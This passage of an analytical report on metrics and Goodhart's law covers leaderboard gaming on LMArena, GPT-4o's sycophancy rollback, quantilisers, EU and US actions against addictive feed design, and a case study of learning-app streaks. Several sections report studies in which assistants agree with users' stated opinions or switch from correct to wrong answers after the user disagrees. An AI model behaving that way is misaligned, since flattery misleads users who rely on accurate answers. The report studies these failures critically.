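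LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that companies can pick the luckier score. A better reply was that new votes keep arriving after a release and reduce the effect of luck. LMArena estimated that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It said the critics' much larger estimates came from a simulation with arbitrary settings. Those estimates are unreliable, since the critics' paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

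LMArena also said that any company could test versions privately, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. But it agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena's business depends on trust in its rankings.

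New votes can remove luck but not the effect of choosing or training a model to please voters. LMArena sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit, and it is right if the most popular model is also the most useful. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own rankings. The result still suggests that a model can get better at one style of question without becoming much more capable.

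Voters may also respond to presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies a French government-backed arena with about 137,000 decisive votes, notes that such rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy. When researchers earlier adjusted LMArena's ranking for the length and formatting of answers, the order changed, but they couldn't tell whether voters had been misled by the formatting or whether well-organised answers were better. Fleisig and colleagues also found, in simulations with more than 100,000 public votes, that cheating could raise the rank of almost every model they tested.

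### Stated aims and measured behaviour

OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. Those rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April update. But the A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the company admits it lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The rule against sycophancy had little effect on the launch because no metric measured it and the testers' impressions carried too little weight.

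Later tests suggest that the gap between aims and behaviour did not close completely. Naveed and Fain found that, without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated opinion in 72% to 80% of cases across three sets of questions. A model that ignored the user's opinion would average about 50%. The accuracy-first instructions reduced agreement from 71.7% to 54.8% on the set where the default version agreed least. ChatGPT adds its own instructions, so these figures do not show exactly what its users experience.

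Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. But they measured how willing people said they were to return, which may differ from what people do. OpenAI's quick reversal also shows that obvious flattery can embarrass a company. Milder flattery, which people mistake for fairness, is unlikely to cause a similar outcry.

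### What ratings catch

Ratings are still useful for training and testing assistants. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users ask about far more things than any team of experts could anticipate, and even Singh and colleagues credit Chatbot Arena with capturing open-ended uses that multiple-choice tests miss. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o within days of its release, after its own tests had missed it.

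Ratings can also show that an accurate assistant is unpleasant. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. People may ignore correct advice from an assistant they find disrespectful.

Approval is most informative when users can check the result themselves, as a programmer can by running the code, and least informative when they ask because they can't judge the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A user who has persuaded an assistant to drop a correct diagnosis may well approve of the new answer.

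### Testing whether approval still tracks benefit

A company could test this by training several versions of an assistant that differ only in how much weight they give to user ratings. It would randomly assign consenting users to these versions and compare the ratings with outcomes that are not used in training.

Researchers could include some users who hold a common misconception about a question with a known answer. These users would discuss the question with the assistant, rate the conversation, and answer the question again a week later without help. Unlike Naveed and Fain's studies, this would measure both approval and accuracy for the same conversation. For personal conflicts, researchers could ask the other person, with everyone's consent, whether things had improved. If giving ratings more weight raised approval but led to more wrong answers and worse relationships, approval would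 no longer track benefit. If approval, accuracy and relationships all improved, the company would have good reason to keep using ratings for questions of that kind.

The test could be modest in size but would have to be long. About 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach even half of its eventual effect on daily use. If people adjust to assistants as slowly, a test of a week or two would miss most of the effect on how much they rely on an assistant.

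## Ways to limit what a metric decides

A company that finds its ratings no longer track benefit can limit their use in five ways. From strictest to loosest, it can stop collecting them, collect them without showing them, show them without rewarding high scores, require only a minimum score, or maximise scores within limits. The stricter options suit people who think counting damages certain goods, or who fear value capture. Muller's argument supports removing the reward. People who want more and better measurement will usually prefer to keep the target and limit how hard anyone pursues it.

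### Not collecting the number

Not collecting a number rules out every later use of it, including uses nobody has thought of yet. If a messaging company never scores friendships by the number of messages exchanged, no later team can rank a user's friends by those scores or turn them into a target. Not collecting the number also avoids any harm from the counting itself, as when a company works out what price a user would accept to drop a friend.

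American law already restricts some data collection. The states that sued Meta accused it of breaking a children's privacy law by collecting data about users under 13, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the accusation.

The drawback of not collecting data is that harms only the data would reveal go unnoticed. In February 2026, the European Commission criticised TikTok for, among other things, ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (Știrile ProTV, *Comisia Europeană*). Users would have been no safer if the company had recorded neither measure.

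Sampling can sometimes reduce the amount of personal data a metric requires. A company could estimate the share of its teenage users who were scrolling at 2 a.m. without keeping a permanent file on every child. If it checked the night-time use of 5,000 of them, chosen at random, and then deleted the records, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

### Collecting without showing

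Etkin's students wore taped-up pedometers, so the researchers had the step counts but the students did not. Instagram and Facebook have both tested something similar by hiding the number of likes on posts. On Instagram, reports of unpleasant comparisons fell by 2%. If 200 in every 1,000 users would otherwise have reported one, four fewer did.

Hiding like counts may have only a small effect because people can still compare other things, such as each other's holiday photographs. The software can also still use likes to decide which photographs appear first.

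In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with American attorneys general to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18, subject to a judge's approval. Meta (2026) said that under the settlement, teenagers would by default not see the number of likes and reactions on their own posts or anyone else's. NPR described the same term as a ban on displaying these numbers on minors' posts.

When like counts are hidden, readers lose a rough guide to, for example, which of forty answers to a plumbing question to try first. Hiding a number from users while the company keeps it also makes the company's decisions harder to dispute.

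### Showing without rewarding

The American bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a sign of lasting relationships, then put intense pressure on staff to do more of it. Thomas and Uminsky recount that employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit-card accounts. The bank could have published the number of products per customer every month without much risk, as long as nobody's job depended on it.

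Facebook applied the same restriction to software in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts. This removed the advantage that the 2018 formula had given to posts that start arguments. Two other platforms at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues also reported using modified rankings for political and health posts. Cunningham and colleagues give no measurement of the effect of Facebook's change, so the example shows that a large platform can remove such a weight but not how much removing it helps.

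Removing one weight gives the remaining weights more influence, as the two posts from the start of this report show. With a weight of 5 on comments, B ranks first. With no weight on comments, A scores 0.10 and B 0.04, so A ranks first because more people will like it. Removing a weight improves the feed only if the remaining signals are better signs of value.

Engineers also have to decide which posts are political. A complaint about a school closure might count. A publisher whose posts lose reach when they are labeled political also has a reason to disguise them.

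### Requiring only enough

A team can set a target for a metric and give no credit for exceeding it. This would have helped in the feed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled, where true utility peaked at 20 and then fell to 14.1 as software maximized the proxy.

The company could have required only that the proxy reach some minimum, and used the remaining attention and screen space for diversity and community well-being, which the proxy left out. Any minimum between 6 and 13 would have given a utility of at least 18.6, so the company would have needed only to avoid the extremes, not to find the best point.

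Meta's agreement with the states contains a requirement of this kind. Meta must meet specific goals for how rarely its age checks mistake a minor for an adult, and outside auditors will test the results. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, praised this requirement in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) because he thinks Meta should answer for "effectiveness, not effort". Requiring the lowest possible rate of this error would be worse, since Meta could reach zero by treating every user as a minor.

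Minimums also help when people disagree about how much one goal matters relative to another. Parents and teachers who can't agree on how to weigh music against arithmetic may still agree that every child should have some of both. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) uses the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisfice" for such compromises, which everyone finds acceptable although nobody considers them best.

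A minimum standard can distort the results recorded near the threshold, and it doesn't reward improvement beyond it. English ambulance services with an eight-minute standard recorded a suspicious number of responses at just under eight minutes, and a service that already met the standard gained nothing by arriving in six. Someone also has to raise the minimum when it becomes too easy.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

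If a team does want software to pursue a high score, it can limit how far the software departs from choices people already trust. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method called a quantiliser, which works in three steps:

1. Pick a trusted baseline, meaning a way of choosing that people know to be acceptable, such as the past choices of human editors.
2. Rank the options the baseline might choose by their score, and keep the top share, q.
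3. Choose at random from those, in the same proportions as the baseline would.

If the baseline would choose a certain post with probability b, the quantiliser chooses it with probability b ÷ q when the post is in the top share, and never otherwise. No post can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that:

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ expected harm of the baseline ÷ q

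If q = 0.1 and the editors would choose a seriously harmful post once in 10,000 times, the quantiliser would choose one at most once in 1,000 times. That worst case occurs when every harmful post scores high enough to be in the top tenth. Software that always took the highest score might choose a harmful post every time. The quantiliser's limit holds no matter how wrong the score is or why.

The logging bug described earlier gave one post in a thousand a wildly wrong score. If the software had picked at random from the top tenth of the 10,000 posts, it would have chosen a bugged post at most 1% of the time, and the average true value of its picks would have been about 9.5 instead of 5.0.

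A quantiliser also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues warned about, in which training makes a very rare answer common despite a KL penalty. With q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million answer could become no more frequent than one in 100,000.

This protection gives up some value when the score is accurate. The table covers the case where the score is accurate and the values of the options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

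| Share to choose from (q) | Average value of the choice | Most that expected harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline itself) | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1,000 times |

Each step down the table brings a smaller gain than the one before and multiplies the possible harm by ten. A team that knew its score was perfect would do better to pick the top option out of 10,000, which is worth 3.9.

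The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Someone has to know that the baseline is safe enough for ten times its harm to be tolerable, and Thomas and Uminsky point out that the method is sensitive to how well people understand this. The harm of an option must also not depend on how the software came to choose it. This assumption fails for a feed if writers learn how posts are scored and flood the pool with posts written to score well, because the pool is then no longer the one the editors knew. Finally, the bound covers only one choice or one complete plan. If software makes three choices in a row this way and the harm depends on their combination, the harmful combination can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

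### Several metrics and the people behind them

Thomas and Uminsky suggest less mathematical limits. They want organisations to look at several metrics without reducing them to one score, combine the numbers with qualitative accounts, and involve the people a system will affect most. To judge diversity at a technology company, for example, they would listen to employees and look beyond hiring to promotion, share ownership, how long people stay, and how many harassment victims have signed non-disclosure agreements.

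Using several metrics makes gaming harder because people have to game them all at once. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours alone, but switched to seven criteria, including the quality of a lawyer's work, mentoring, and contribution to the community.

But a bonus is a single sum of money, so somebody at the firm still has to combine the seven criteria, with or without a formula. A feed's ranking function also has to put one post on top, so it combines its signals, which may number in the hundreds, into one score. Whenever software has to produce an order from several metrics, it weights them to make one.

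A person deciding whether to launch a feature can judge each measure separately instead of adding them into one score. Suppose a change raises time spent by 6%, lowers users' satisfaction by 3% and leaves the variety of news sources unchanged. A sum with equal weights comes to +3, which favours the change. A rule that no measure may fall by more than 1% rejects it, however much time spent rises. Such a rule still lets small losses add up. Ten changes that each lowered satisfaction by 0.9% would all pass, and together they would lower it by more than 8%. Comparison with a holdout group that received none of the ten would show the total drop.

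Adding metrics helps only if they cover different things. Thomas and Uminsky's own paper includes a case where several metrics failed, the essay-grading software used by at least 22 American states. The software checked sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, yet gave high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. England's star ratings for hospitals drew on about 50 kinds of target, and hospitals still gamed them.

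Qualitative accounts can reveal what none of the metrics show, but they help only if they can change the decision. So the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o release, to block launches on qualitative evidence, matters more than the number of expert testers it employs.

Thomas and Uminsky want organisations to involve affected people when they first design a metric, which is earlier than most companies do. This would probably have helped with the health algorithm, since patients with poor access to care could have explained why low spending did not mean good health. It would help less with a feed, where the affected people want different things and someone has to decide who represents the people a user insults. The paper's case studies document how metrics fail, but none compares organisations that adopted the three remedies with organisations that didn't.

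### Secret or open

Publishing a metric lets people criticise it but also helps them game it. Manheim, who helped to draw up the four routes of Goodhart's law, discusses keeping metrics secret, choosing them at random, and choosing them after the work is done. If academics applying for tenure don't know which measures the committee will use, they have less reason to chase any one of them. He acknowledges that this raises problems of fairness and transparency. Applicants may reasonably want to know what their employer expects, and a committee that chooses its measures afterwards can use that choice to favour its friends.

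Computer security has long had the same argument. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the modern view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it because secrecy gives false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws that an attacker may find anyway.

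The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because engineers can repair a faulty cipher, but no known repair makes a proxy identical to the value it stands for. Still, publishers worked out what Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded without seeing the code, by watching which posts did well. Secrecy works least well against the people with the most to gain, because they will run the most experiments.

The rules of a metric can be public while a random draw keeps secret what will be measured, much as a modern cipher has a public method and a secret key. A school authority could announce that it will test three of ten subjects each year and draw them after lessons have ended. Teachers would know the rules and could object to them, but could not safely neglect any subject, since each has a 30% chance of being tested. Luck would affect each school's results, so the authority should not close a school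 over a single draw.

Secrecy is hard to justify for a formula used to decide who gets medical care, because people who can't see the formula can't show that it is wrong. It is easier to justify for a threshold used to detect fraud or, as in Shipman's case, murder.

### Addictive design before regulators and juries

During 2026, regulators and courts began to limit what platforms could do to increase engagement. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its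 recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram in July. In the Commission's view, users can easily dismiss Meta's time reminders, and parental controls take time and some technical skill (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). Meta replied that the Commission had not properly accounted for its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day.

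On 6 November, the European Commission made a further finding against TikTok, about the recommendations themselves. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. This finding comes closer to challenging engagement as an objective than the complaints about scrolling do. TikTok called it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All three findings are preliminary, but if the Commission confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

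Two US juries ruled against Meta on 24 and 25 March (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Only the second verdict, in Los Angeles, was mainly about addictive design. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

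The first verdict, in New Mexico, led to a $375 million penalty. Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features* gives the grounds as misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. The combined penalty had grown to $942 million by October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). A second Los Angeles case produced no verdict because all the companies settled, and the next test trials are due in March 2027.

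Meta's August agreement with the states will probably affect more teenagers than either verdict, if the court approves it. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR, though others report $18 billion. It also agreed to hide likes, limit minors to two hours a day by default, and block their use between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. The two-hour limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, which addresses the complaint that a company acting alone would lose users to its rivals. Béjar objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, because it reduces how long teenagers see the recommendations without changing what the software selects.

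Europe's next step is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November and which would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that an authority enforcing the rules on addictive features would not have to show that a breach was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament consider an off switch too weak and want the features off by default. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that few people use the controls they already have supports this view. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

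"Addictive design" still has no precise, settled definition. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text in the autumn of 2026, in the proposed Digital Fairness Act and in a proposal on children's safety called the KIDS Act. The Commission's earlier findings named features, but a list of features is a poor test because the same feature affects people differently. Autoplay is convenient for someone listening to an album but can keep someone awake who is trying to go to sleep. A definition could instead depend on what the company intended or on how many users lose control, and each would need different evidence. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the proposal but say parts of the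 text need clarification.

### Deciding about a daily streak

Snapchat's streaks, which count the days in a row that two friends have kept in touch, were among the features that the teenagers in the second Los Angeles case blamed for their compulsive use. Learning apps often have streaks too, and the argument for them is stronger there because regular practice helps people learn. Suppose a company that teaches Spanish is deciding whether to add streaks.

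A streak can be a misleading measure of how much someone practises. A learner who studies for half an hour a day but takes every seventh day off practises on about 313 days a year and never has a streak longer than six, while someone who taps through one easy exercise every night reaches 365. Even a learner with a 95% chance of practising on any given day, independently of other days, has only a 0.6% chance of practising on all of the next 100 days.

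This matters more the harder anyone optimises the number. A small streak counter in the corner of the screen puts mild pressure on learners. But if the company asks a team to lengthen streaks, the team may test hundreds of reminders, animations and warnings and keep whichever ones work. Those will be good at getting people to open the app at 11.50 p.m., whether or not they learn anything.

Learners can choose the shortest lesson, and the company can make short lessons shorter so that fewer streaks break. Both would raise the number and weaken its link with learning Spanish. If friends can see the streak, learners would also find it harder to stop because they have a reputation to protect.

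Counting may also change the activity. In Etkin's research, readers enjoyed reading less when they could see a page count, although people who thought of reading as useful seemed unaffected. Many people learn Spanish for a practical reason, such as a job or talking with in-laws, so a count might not harm them. It is more likely to spoil the enjoyment of someone who reads Spanish poetry for pleasure. Nobody can settle this from studies of colouring and pedometers, so the company should ask its own learners.

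A learner should also be able to change what the app counts. The app could let people set, change or turn off a weekly minimum, such as practising on five days out of seven. The person who has a 95% chance of practising each day would have about a 95% chance of meeting that minimum 14 weeks in a row. A missed day would set them back very little, and so would a week's holiday if the app kept their record and started afresh the next week.

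The company should therefore record practice days, show them only to the learner, set a weekly minimum instead of a daily streak, and avoid basing staff bonuses on them. For children, it should leave the count off until a parent and child ask for it. With this design, some people who need the threat of a broken streak will practise less.

To measure that harm, the company could randomly give new learners a daily streak, a weekly minimum or no count, and test their Spanish after three months. It should test everyone it assigned, including those who gave up, because if a streak drives away half the learners, those who stay may be the stronger half. Before the test starts, the company should decide who will act on the result. If the streak gets people to open the app more often but they remember no more Spanish, a manager whose bonus depends on daily users should not decide whether it stays.
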